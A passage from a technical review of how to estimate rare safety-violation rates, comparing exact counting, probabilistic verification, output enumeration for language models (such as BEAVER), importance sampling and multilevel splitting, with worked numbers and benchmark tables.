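| Model_2_68 | 2 | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21% to 69.1% | 45 min |
| Model_5_09 | 5 | None | Stopped at 24 h | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
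| Model_10_76 | 10 | None | Stopped at 24 h | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | None | Stopped at 24 h | 0.45% to 5.01% | 246 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | None | Stopped at 24 h | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

The exact counter finished only for policies with two inputs. None of the measured violation rates is low, and sampling measures rates like these much faster. In a follow-up paper, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) sampled a million inputs for ACAS Xu 2.1 in 0.6 seconds and found a violation rate of 0.75%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. CountingProVe's interval is more than four percentage points wide after four hours.

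These times also give a rough break-even rate. At two million samples a second, sampling could draw 28 billion inputs in the 234 minutes that the exact counter took on Model_2_20, enough to measure a rate of about $1.4\times10^{-8}$ to within 10%. The real break-even rate could be quite different, because the two experiments used different computers and exact counting might take less time on a network with a tiny unsafe region.

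CountingProVe estimates the number of violating inputs without exploring the whole tree of boxes. It finds some violating inputs by sampling, splits the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After $s$ splits, the remaining box is small enough to count its violations exactly, and multiplying that count by $2^s$ gives an estimate for the whole space. The algorithm then lowers this estimate by multiplying it by $2^{-\beta}$.

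With the paper's setting of $\beta=0.02$, the lowered estimate averages 98.6% of the true value. By Markov's inequality, a single run has at most a 98.6% chance of overestimating the true value, so the chance that 350 independent runs all overestimate it is at most 0.8%. The lowest of the 350 estimates is therefore a lower limit with 99% confidence. To get an upper limit on the violation rate, the algorithm does the same for the safe inputs and subtracts the result from 1.

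This subtraction makes the method unsuitable for rare violations. Even if every input is safe, the lower limit on the safe share averages at most 98.6%, so the upper limit on the violation rate averages at least 1.4%. For ACAS Xu 3.3, which has no violations of this property, CountingProVe gave an interval of 0% to 2.54% after about four hours. An ordinary yes-or-no verifier took 74 seconds to prove that there were none. Lowering CountingProVe's upper limit to one in a million with the same confidence would require a $\beta$ so small that the algorithm would need about 4.9 million runs. Naive sampling can support that limit with the same number of policy queries if none finds a violation, and a query takes far less time than a run.

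### Mapping the unsafe region

A developer may also want to know where the unsafe inputs are, for example to retrain the policy there or hand control to a backup system. The follow-up introduced ε-ProVe, which replaces the verifier with random tests. It draws 3,500 inputs from each box and declares the box safe if all of them are safe. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.5% of each such box is safe.

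The guarantee leaves room for violations. The authors ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had declared safe for one two-input network, and found violating inputs in two of them, making up as much as 0.0488% of a box. That is well within the guarantee but nearly 500 times a rate of one in a million. For ACAS Xu 2.1, ε-ProVe returned 2,462 boxes. To guarantee that at most one part in a million of each box is unsafe, the method would need about 36 billion samples for that many boxes. Sampling the whole space would support the same limit overall with 6.9 million samples, provided none were violations.

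The boxes also leave some of the safe region uncovered. For ACAS Xu 2.1, they cover 97.47% of the input space. The remaining 2.53% is more than three times the sampled violation rate.

Other researchers work with the preimage of an action, the set of inputs for which the network chooses that action. An exact method divides the input space into pieces on which the network is linear. These pieces can follow slanted boundaries that boxes can only approximate, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead computes one set of polytopes that lies inside the preimage and another that contains it, then refines both by further splitting. If the action is unsafe, the fractions of the input space that the two sets fill are proven lower and upper bounds on the violation rate for uniform inputs.

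Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches with their own method, RF-ProVe, in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. RF-ProVe uses decision trees to propose boxes and random tests to check them. VCAS is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and Dubinsrejoin is a flight-control task with a larger network.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Share of the preimage covered | Share wrongly included | Time |
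|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Covering 90% of an unsafe region would be enough to estimate its volume to within about 10%, but these methods rely on sampling to reach that coverage. RF-ProVe trains its trees on 20,000 random inputs. If one input in a million is unsafe, there is a 98% chance that the trees will have no unsafe examples to learn from. The comparison also estimated each approximate method's coverage of the preimage from 10,000 random inputs, which wouldn't work for such a small region either.

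In their 2026 survey of verification methods for reinforcement-learning policies, Marzari and colleagues conclude that exact enumeration doesn't scale to larger networks or complex properties. It often produces so many fragments that it runs out of memory. They recommend enumeration for locating and measuring unsafe regions, but for large policies they consider it more practical to use the probabilistic versions, which give up certainty for speed. That is reasonable when debugging a policy that fails often, but an error of 0.3% is far too large when the violation rate is one in a million.

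### Stopping before every box is settled

As with a finite list, an unfinished count still gives guaranteed lower and upper limits on the violation rate. Here the unresolved mass is the undecided volume. In the two-input example, the limits are 50% and 100% after the first split and 75% and 100% after the second. After the third, both are 87.5%.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, designed an algorithm around these limits. It processes the most probable undecided boxes first, and the user can stop it at any time. They proved that the two limits converge to the true probability if the verifier's ranges tighten as the boxes shrink and inputs exactly on the boundary have zero probability. On an ACAS Xu robustness problem, their algorithm averaged 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for the earlier tool SpaceScanner. They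 note that they don't correct for rounding errors in the calculated probability, which matter more when that probability is tiny.

For a rare violation, the limits stay uninformative for a long time. If 0.1% of the volume is undecided and the rest is safe, the tester knows only that the violation rate $p$ is at most 0.1%, and can't tell whether it is $10^{-6}$ or zero. The upper limit can't get close to $p$ until the undecided volume is smaller than $p$. To know $p$ to within 10%, the tester has to reduce the undecided volume to about a fifth of $p$ and report the midpoint of the two limits.

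A partial count can still greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the verifier has proven everything safe except for boxes with a total volume of $10^{-4}$, and the true violation rate is $10^{-6}$. All the violations then lie in the undecided boxes, where they make up 1% of the inputs. The tester can sample from those boxes alone and multiply the violation rate found there by $10^{-4}$. Estimating the true rate to within ±10% takes about 38,000 samples from the boxes, instead of 384 million from the whole space.

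### When volume is not probability

The unsafe region's share of the input volume equals the probability of an unsafe decision only if all inputs are equally likely. Suppose a policy acts unsafely whenever an obstacle is closer than 1 metre, and its sensor measures up to 100 metres. The unsafe region is 1% of the volume, but if the policy makes only one decision in a million at that range, only one in a million is unsafe. The volume share can also underestimate the probability, if the policy spends most of its time in a small, unsafe part of the input space.

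Boetius and colleagues deal with this by weighting each box by its probability under a stated input distribution. Their method needs a formula for that probability. Such formulas exist for independent inputs, mixtures of simple distributions and many models with correlated inputs, but not for the images a camera will capture in use. Sampling pixels uniformly is no substitute, because the resulting images look like static.

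### From one unsafe action to a violation

All these methods examine a single decision, but the violation rate in an episode depends on the whole sequence of decisions. An unsafe action may do no harm if the policy corrects it a moment later. Conversely, if the property being checked covers only obstacles directly ahead, a robot that always satisfies it may still hit one from the side. Marzari and colleagues warn in their survey that a policy can pass a check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors add up.

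A single-step rate can sometimes provide an upper limit on the failure rate over a whole episode. If a policy takes an unsafe action in one decision in a billion, averaged over the situations it meets, the chance of any unsafe action in a 1,000-step episode is at most one in a million. The same limit applies to the violation rate if every violation requires at least one unsafe action. The policy's own actions determine which situations it meets, so the tester needs a simulator or a model of the environment to find the distribution of those situations.

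To measure the violation rate of an episode directly, the tester can treat the whole episode as one function of the starting state and every random disturbance. If the wind has two components at each of 100 steps, that function has 200 inputs in addition to the starting state, which is generally far too many for box splitting. Another approach computes a region that contains all the reachable states at each step, using the region from the previous step. Over longer episodes, the region includes more states that the system can't reach, so it may eventually include collisions that cannot happen. According to the survey, finding the probability of rare events over long episodes is an open problem, and multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks.

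## Language models: adding up output probabilities

The outputs of a language model are discrete, so a tester doesn't need to divide them into regions, but there are so many that enumerating them is difficult. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so finding the probability of a particular text takes little compute, even when that probability is very small. Bounding the total probability of all violating texts is much harder.

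### Scoring a known text

Suppose a violating answer has three tokens. The model gives the first token a probability of 0.9. Given the first token, the second has a probability of 0.02, and given the first two, the third has a probability of 0.005. The probability that an answer begins with these three tokens is

$$0.9\times0.02\times0.005=0.00009$$

If the answer must also stop there, the product needs one more factor, the probability of the token that marks the end.

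Scoring the three tokens takes at most three forward passes, or runs of the network. It usually takes one, because a transformer (the standard design for language models) computes next-token probabilities at every position in its input. With sampling, it takes about 33,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing this one, and about 4.3 million to estimate its probability to within 10%. Scoring would still take one pass if the third token had a probability of $10^{-12}$.

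A tester with a list of violating texts, such as a password in several formats, can compute the model's probability of producing each one and add up the probabilities. The sum is exact if no text on the list is the beginning of another. If one is, the tester counts only the shorter text, because its probability already includes that of the longer one.

The calculation has to use the same sampling settings as the deployed system. Many systems sample only from the $k$ most likely tokens (top-$k$ sampling) or change the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. If the system samples from the top 40 tokens and the third token in the example ranks 41st, the answer's probability is zero.

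### Measuring memorised text

Researchers use this kind of scoring to measure how readily a model reproduces its training data. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text, picks the most likely token at each step, and checks whether the next 50 tokens match the original. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead computed the probability that the model would generate the original next 50 tokens. In one example, Pythia 12B had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the text with top-40 sampling, but the usual test missed it because one of the tokens was only the second most likely at its step.

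They also checked the calculation against sampling. They generated 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the computed probabilities. The usual test found that Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of 10,000 examples from a collection of Enron emails. With top-40 sampling and enough attempts, the model could reproduce up to 9.04% of them.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 200 books and 14 models. The study moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and counted a passage as extractable if its second half had a probability of at least 0.1% given the first. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows, and calculating the probabilities takes one forward pass per window. With sampling, a tester would need about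 3,000 continuations per window, or four billion tokens for the book, to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage at the 0.1% threshold. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including *1984*.

Exact scoring becomes impractical if near-copies also count. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{12}$ ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an algorithm that searches for the most probable near-copies. At each step, the algorithm keeps about 20 of the most probable partial texts, extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens and discards the rest. It then adds up the exact probabilities of the finished texts that are close enough to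 the original. The sum is a guaranteed lower bound on the total probability of near-copies, because any that the search missed could only increase it.

The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples, whereas reliable sampling takes an estimated 100,000 samples at a probability of 0.1%. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the search found 89.4% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. On Wikipedia text, it raised the share of sequences that count as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, from 1.42% to 2.57%. The search works because memorised text is unusually probable. A rare violation may start with an improbable token, in which case the search would discard it at once.

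### When the violating texts are unknown

A tester usually can't list the violating answers in advance. The alternative is to explore the tree of possible answers, in which each branch adds a token. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this with a program that keeps a list of unresolved texts and their probabilities:

1. Start with the empty answer, which has a probability of 1.
2. Take the most probable text off the list.
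3. If it is incomplete, run one forward pass and add all its one-token extensions to the list.
4. If it is complete, run the detector and add its probability to the safe total or the violating total.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no text on the list has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or the budget runs out.

Whenever the program stops, the total probability of the violating outputs it has found is a lower bound on the prompt's violation rate. Adding the probability it has not yet resolved gives an upper bound. An unfinished list of inputs gives bounds in the same way.

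In the paper's toy example, a user asks for a command that lists files, and any answer containing `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd` is a violation. The first pass gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15 and `rm` 0.12, with the rest divided among three other options. With a tolerance of 0.08, the search stops after eight passes:

| Result | Answers | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | `ls -la` (0.30), `ls` (0.18), `echo ~` (0.10) | 0.58 |
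| Violating | `rm -rf /home` (0.09) | 0.09 |
| Unresolved | All others | 0.33 |

The violation rate is therefore between 0.09 and 0.42. If no later token can undo a violation, the search can count every answer that begins with `rm` or `chmod` as violating, without exploring further. This raises the lower bound to 0.17 and saves three passes.

### Why the most probable text comes first

Adding a token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1, so when a partial answer has a probability above the tolerance, every shorter text leading to it does too. Any search that resolves every partial answer above the tolerance must expand all of them. BEAVER expands exactly these, so no search of this kind can reach the tolerance in fewer passes.

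This also limits the computation. At any given length, the probabilities of all partial answers add up to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of them can exceed a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. For answers of up to $L$ tokens, the search therefore takes fewer than $L/\varepsilon$ passes. With 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, that is fewer than 32,000 passes.

The proof concerns the probability of the most likely unresolved text, not the total unresolved probability. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and splits into a thousand equally likely continuations, while another has a probability of 0.3 and always ends at the next token. BEAVER expands the first opening before the second. If the budget allows only one more pass, expanding the second would resolve 30% of the probability instead of none. The rule therefore doesn't always give the narrowest bounds for a fixed budget, though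 a tester can't know beforehand which expansion would resolve more.

A small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small unresolved mass either. If a thousand unresolved texts each have a probability of 0.0005, each is below a tolerance of 0.001, but together they make up half the total probability.

### Tests on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts combined ordinary benchmark requests with instructions designed to provoke violations.

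| Task | Violation | Maximum answer | Tolerance | Budget per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The answer contains an email address from a list of 3,294 | 16 tokens | 0.01 | 500 passes |
| Insecure code | The code matches a rule for known weaknesses | 32 tokens | 0.001 | 2,500 passes |
| Toxicity | A classifier scores any part of the answer, from its start, at 0.5 or more | 32 tokens | 0.001 | 2,500 passes |

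They called a prompt "risky" if its violation rate was above 10% and "safe" if at most 10%. Prompts whose bounds fell on both sides of 10% remained undecided. For comparison, they built a sampling verifier, which draws complete answers and adds the exact probability of each new one to the safe or violating total. Drawing the same answer again uses more passes without improving the bounds.

On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier, with 4.4 times fewer passes. On insecure code, it certified 1.2 times as many with 1.5 times fewer passes. On privacy, the two verifiers gave almost the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed about 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

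The table gives the toxicity results, with bounds on the violation rate averaged over the 300 prompts.

| Model | BEAVER's bounds | Lower bound from sampling verifier | Risky / safe / undecided (BEAVER) | Average passes (BEAVER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 0.3% | 54 / 142 / 104 | 560 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 4.6% | 281 / 1 / 18 | 595 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to 99.6% | 2.3% | 262 / 0 / 38 | 447 |
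| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% to 43% | 0.4% | 93 / 74 / 133 | 579 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 2.8% | 279 / 1 / 20 | 511 |

BEAVER's large advantage on toxicity probably comes partly from detecting toxic answers early. Once an answer's opening is toxic, BEAVER counts every possible ending at once, while the sampling verifier adds the probability of one complete answer at a time. A sampling verifier that also counted all the endings at once would have been a stronger baseline.

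The baseline also had to produce bounds that are certain. Most testers would accept a confidence interval, which needs far fewer answers. The full budget of 2,500 passes generates about 78 answers of 32 tokens. If none of them were violations, the rule of three would put the violation rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. BEAVER used about 595 passes per prompt for Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, enough to generate about 19 full-length answers. If 13 of those 19 were toxic, the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 43% to 87%, which is easily enough to conclude that the rate is above 10%.

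Guaranteed bounds have an advantage when there are many prompts. With 300 separate intervals at 95% confidence, about 15 may miss the true rate, whereas BEAVER's bounds should all hold. But a tester can raise the confidence of a result with no failures to 99.99% by generating about three times as many answers, so the advantage is modest unless the application needs a proof.

### How small a rate can enumeration bound?

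These tests don't show that BEAVER can bound a violation rate of one in a million. Their risk threshold was 100,000 times higher. As with undecided boxes, proving a limit that low requires an unresolved mass below one in a million, and the average unresolved mass on toxicity was between 21% and 39%.

The shortcuts that make the search practical already prevent this. At each expansion, the program takes the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability, keeps at most 500 of them, and counts the rest as unresolved. These cutoffs and a limit on the length of the list left an average of 1.8% of the probability unresolved on toxicity and 2.4% on insecure code. A test for rare violations would have to keep far more tokens, which would make the list much longer.

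Lowering the tolerance helps slowly. Wadhwa and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B with a budget large enough to reach each tolerance:

| Tolerance | Unresolved, insecure code | Passes | Unresolved, toxicity | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.3% | 219 | 26.8% | 82 |
| 0.001 | 24.7% | 1,161 | 22.4% | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 15.3% | 6,126 | 17.8% | 4,068 |

Each tenfold cut took five to seven times as many passes, but reduced the unresolved mass by only about a third on insecure code and a fifth on toxicity. If the trend for insecure code continued, getting the unresolved mass below one in a million would take about 25 more cuts and roughly $10^{22}$ passes. This extrapolation is very crude because the trend could change once the search resolves most typical answers. Sampling three million answers of 32 tokens takes about $10^8$ passes and, if all of them are clean, supports the same one-in-a-million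 limit at 95% confidence.

The unresolved mass is large because a model can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 32 steps. It has about 4.3 billion possible answers, each with a probability of $2.3\times10^{-10}$. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would make 1,023 passes without completing any answers. Exploring the whole tree would take about 4.3 billion passes, so the break-even rate for a ±10% estimate would be about $3\times10^{-6}$. For 64-token answers, it would be about $10^{-15}$.

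Settings that favour likely tokens make enumeration easier. With a temperature of 0.7 and sampling restricted to the most likely tokens that together make up 80% of the probability, up to a maximum of 20 tokens, the average unresolved mass for Qwen3-4B on insecure code fell from 24.8% to 1.1%, and the search needed 305 passes instead of 1,134. Calculating with these settings is right if the deployed system uses them, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change them.

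Enumeration is most useful when the output is short and has few options. If a model must reply with one token, "approve" or "reject", a single pass gives the probability of each reply, even if one is a billion times less likely than the other. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies enumeration to a transformer that writes plans as sequences of operations. The method builds a Markov chain from part of the model's output distribution and uses PRISM to compute an interval for each input. The model scored 100% on its test set, but that score doesn't account for the unlikely operations that a system using random sampling will eventually choose.

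### Searching for violations first

A tester who wants only a lower bound can look for violations and ignore the rest of the tree. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) guide this search with the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt and find the average difference between the two groups' activations. The search then favours partial answers that are probable and similar to the harmful ones. A poor guide weakens the bound but never invalidates it, because the method adds only the exact probabilities of violations it has found.

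With a budget of about 1,000 tokens per test, the lower bounds ranged from zero to about $1.3\times10^{-6}$, and the smallest nonzero one was about $4\times10^{-34}$. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no violations, which gave upper limits between about 4% and 28%. For the prompt with the highest lower bound, the two methods together place the violation rate between about one in a million and one in ten. The nonzero lower bound proves that a violation is possible, but the rate remains uncertain by a factor of about 75,000.

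Wadhwa and colleagues implemented this method themselves and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. For each prompt, they allowed it as many passes as BEAVER had used, although it went somewhat over that number. The table shows how many prompts each method certified as risky.

| Method | Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
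| BEAVER | 19 | 18 | 8 | 47 |
| Sampling verifier | 17 | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Nazeri and colleagues | 12 | 13 | 6 | 20 |

The guided search cannot certify a prompt as safe, because it gives no upper bound on the probability of a violation. The comparison also used the 10% threshold, which favours a method that goes through the most probable answers first. Nobody has compared the two methods on violations with a probability near $10^{-6}$, for which a guided search should be more useful.

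### Sampling prompts and enumerating answers

A deployed model usually receives too many different prompts to enumerate. A mixed design samples prompts from the expected distribution and enumerates the answers to each one. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with their 300 prompts. On privacy, BEAVER certified 153 of them as risky for Qwen3-4B, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 57% for the share of prompts it would certify as risky.

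This interval counts undecided prompts as not risky, so only its lower end is a valid limit on the share of prompts that really are risky. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 of the 300 prompts as risky for the same model, which gives an interval of 14% to 23%, but it left 104 undecided. If all 104 were risky too, the share in the sample would be 53%, and the upper limit would be about 58%.

The same design can estimate the average violation rate. If the tester can compute the exact rate for each sampled prompt, the only remaining sampling error comes from differences between prompts. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of these rates divided by their mean. The number of prompts needed is then about

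$$n=\frac{z^2c^2}{r^2}$$

For ±10% at 95% confidence, this is $384c^2$. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 384 prompts are enough, even if the average rate is one in a billion. But if one prompt in a million always causes a violation and the others never do, $c^2$ is about a million, and the tester needs 384 million prompts, as many as with naive sampling. Enumerating the answers doesn't help find rare prompts. Finding them requires the methods for random inputs described later.

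This design works particularly well for a known text. To estimate how often a model reveals a particular password, a tester can sample prompts and compute the probability that the model's answer to each one starts with the password, which takes about one forward pass per prompt. If the password could also appear later in the answer, the tester again has to consider all the text that might come before it.

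### Long reasoning and tool use

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, so the violation rate is a sum over all possible chains and answers. Even if the model gave its preferred token a probability of 99% at every step, the most likely 1,000-token chain would have a probability of about 0.00004. A search with a tolerance of 0.001 would stop before completing any chain.

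Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the chains instead and enumerated the answers after each one. They drew 50 chains per prompt from two reasoning models, using ten prompts for each task. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, nine of the ten insecure-code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so a single chain per prompt would have been misleading. The formula for sampling prompts also applies to sampling chains. If violations occur only after one chain in a million, the tester still needs hundreds of millions of chains for a ±10% estimate.

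Reading the chain isn't a reliable substitute for checking the answer. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 chains contained draft code that passed the detector, but 80 of them led to a risky answer. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the weakness would appear, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model changed its plan.

Tool use adds probabilities that the model doesn't compute. An agent may read a web page, run a program or wait for a person to reply, and what it writes next depends on the result. A tester can compute the probability of the agent's own tokens in a recorded run, but the probability of the whole run also depends on the probability of each tool result. To explore another branch, the tester must restore the environment to an earlier state and run the tool again, which is often impossible outside a simulation.

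Enumeration also requires the model's next-token probabilities, which are usually available only to the developer or someone with the weights. Even with access, the computed probabilities can vary slightly between runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same verification, between three and six of the 300 verdicts changed. Without access, or when answers are long, testers have to sample. They can still make violations more frequent and correct the estimate for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model.

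## When neither is affordable: reweighting, splitting and extrapolation

Suppose a tester can run a billion forward passes of a language model, enough for about 31 million answers of 32 tokens. Naive sampling can then measure a violation rate to within 10% only if the rate is above about one in 80,000. If none of the answers is a violation, the tester can claim only that the rate is below about one in ten million. Enumerating all possible answers would usually take far more than a billion passes. Robots with ten continuous inputs and the grid with four moving people have the same problem.

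Three approaches can still produce an estimate. Importance sampling makes violations more common in the sample and corrects for the change. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare violation into a series of more likely steps. Extrapolation fits a curve to ordinary behaviour and extends it to the violations. All three rely on some knowledge or assumptions about how violations arise, and the estimate can be badly wrong if these are mistaken.

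### Importance sampling

The tester draws episodes from a new distribution $Q$, under which violations are more common than under the original distribution $P$. Each violation then counts with a weight of $P/Q$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(\tau_i)}{Q(\tau_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\tau_i \text{ contains a violation}]$$

If $Q$ makes an episode 50 times as likely, that episode counts a fiftieth as much, so the estimate still equals $p$ on average. This works only if every violating episode has a positive probability under $Q$.

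Suppose a robot meets a wet floor in one episode in 10,000 and falls in 1% of those, so $p$ is one in a million. In the simulator, the tester makes the floor wet in half of all episodes. Each fall on a wet floor then has weight $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. A run of 100,000 episodes should contain about 500 falls, which gives an estimate of $500\times0.0002/100{,}000=10^{-6}$ with a 95% margin of about 9%. A 10% margin takes about 76,000 episodes, compared with 384 million for naive sampling.

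Suppose the robot also falls in nine out of every million episodes with a dry floor, because of a fault that the tester doesn't know about. This raises the true rate to about $10^{-5}$. The 50,000 dry episodes in the simulation have a 64% chance of containing no falls, which would leave the estimate at $10^{-6}$ with a margin of 9%. If one dry fall does occur, its weight is about 2, which raises the estimate to $2.1\times10^{-5}$, about twice the true rate. The average over many such runs is correct, but most runs give an estimate that is much too low and looks precise, because the missing falls affect neither the estimate nor its measured spread. If the tester had made every floor wet, dry falls couldn't have occurred, and no number of episodes would have corrected the estimate.

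The ideal $Q$ produces only violating episodes, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single episode would give the exact answer. But constructing this $Q$ requires knowing $p$, so in practice testers try to approximate it.

Long episodes make this harder because an episode's weight is a product over its steps. If $Q$ makes each of 100 disturbances in an episode 10% more likely, the episode's weight is about 1/13,800. Episodes that $Q$ makes less likely can have very large weights, so a few of them can dominate the estimate.

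### Policies that ordinary testing passed

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues applied importance sampling to policies trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing or to drive a car without hitting the walls of a track. They trained several policies for each task. The median humanoid policy, trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, fell on average once every 110,000 episodes. Even with 300,000 test episodes, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no falls.

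The finished policy failed too rarely to show which starting positions were dangerous. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict failures from episodes recorded earlier in training, when the policy was weaker, and used its predictions to choose starting positions. Relative to a position's natural frequency, the ideal sampling frequency rises with the square root of the risk, so a position with four times the risk should come up twice as often. The rule uses the square root because the tester controls only the start of the episode and the rest remains random.

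The table gives the number of episodes required. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies.

| Task | Naive sampling | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one humanoid fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the driving failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

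For the humanoid, the predictor cut the testing needed to find a fall by a factor of about 3,100, but the testing needed to estimate the fall rate by a factor of only 34. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to account for every kind of fall, while a search can stop at the first one. The estimates also helped to choose between policies. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, 36 had no failures under naive sampling, so those could not be ranked. With guided testing, they selected a version more than three times as reliable.

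The method assumes that weaker versions of a policy fail in similar ways to the final one. If the final policy falls in a new way, the predictor may assign a low risk to the positions that cause the fall, and the estimate will often be too low. Uesato and colleagues could check their humanoid estimates against 20 million ordinary episodes, but a tester who needs this method usually can't run that many. The researchers suggest running naive sampling alongside the guided test and using the naive estimate if naive sampling finds several failures. Running both takes at most twice as much testing as naive sampling alone.

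### Changing the environment at every step

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, also changed what happens during the episode. Their method, accelerated policy evaluation, learns the risk of failure from each state and makes the environment more likely to move towards risky states. After each step, it updates the estimated risk of the previous state using the estimated risk of the new state and a weight for that one step, so it doesn't need to wait for the episode to end or multiply the weights for all the steps.

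They first tested it in a small gridworld, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a moving block of lava. The method's estimate converged after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for naive sampling. Its episodes were longer, so the reduction in simulated steps was proportionally smaller, from 78,300 to 8,884. The failure rate was about 0.004, which is not rare, and a gridworld this small can be enumerated if its transition probabilities are known. The experiment therefore shows that the method can produce a correct estimate, but not that it works for rare failures.

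In a harder test, a car turned left across another vehicle's path, with a crash probability of $1.7\times10^{-6}$. The table shows the results of five runs of each method.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated evaluation with learned functions | $2.8\times10^{-6}$ | $2.9\times10^{-6}$ | $3.1\times10^{-6}$ |
| Accelerated evaluation on a coarse grid | 0.0024 | 0.00015 | 0.0025 |
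| Cross-entropy method on a coarse grid | About 0 | About 0 | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ |
| Naive sampling | About 0 | About 0 | $1.7\times10^{-6}$ |

The version with learned functions used only about 1,000 episodes. By the end, about 75% of the episodes it generated contained a crash. Its average estimate had the right order of magnitude, but the standard deviation was larger than the true rate, so a single run isn't a reliable measurement.

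The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts $Q$ towards the failures it has found. It produced crashes even more often, yet its estimate was almost zero in every run. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash, as in the example of the wet floor. A high crash rate in the simulation and close agreement between runs are therefore not evidence of an accurate estimate. Root-mean-square error is also misleading here, because it ranks two methods that returned roughly zero above the only one with the right order of magnitude.

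### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a new distribution. It needs a score that shows how close an episode has come to a violation, such as how near a robot has been to a person. The tester chooses a series of increasing levels, $L_1$ to $L_K$, with the violation as the last one. If $S$ is the highest score an episode reaches, and every episode starts above $L_0$, then

$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(S\ge L_k\mid S\ge L_{k-1})$$

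The tester can estimate these larger probabilities one at a time:

1. Run $N$ episodes and record the fraction that reach the first level.
2. Save the simulator's state at the moment each of these episodes reaches it.
3. Start $N$ new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with new random disturbances, and record the fraction that reach the next level.
4. Repeat until the last level, then multiply the fractions.

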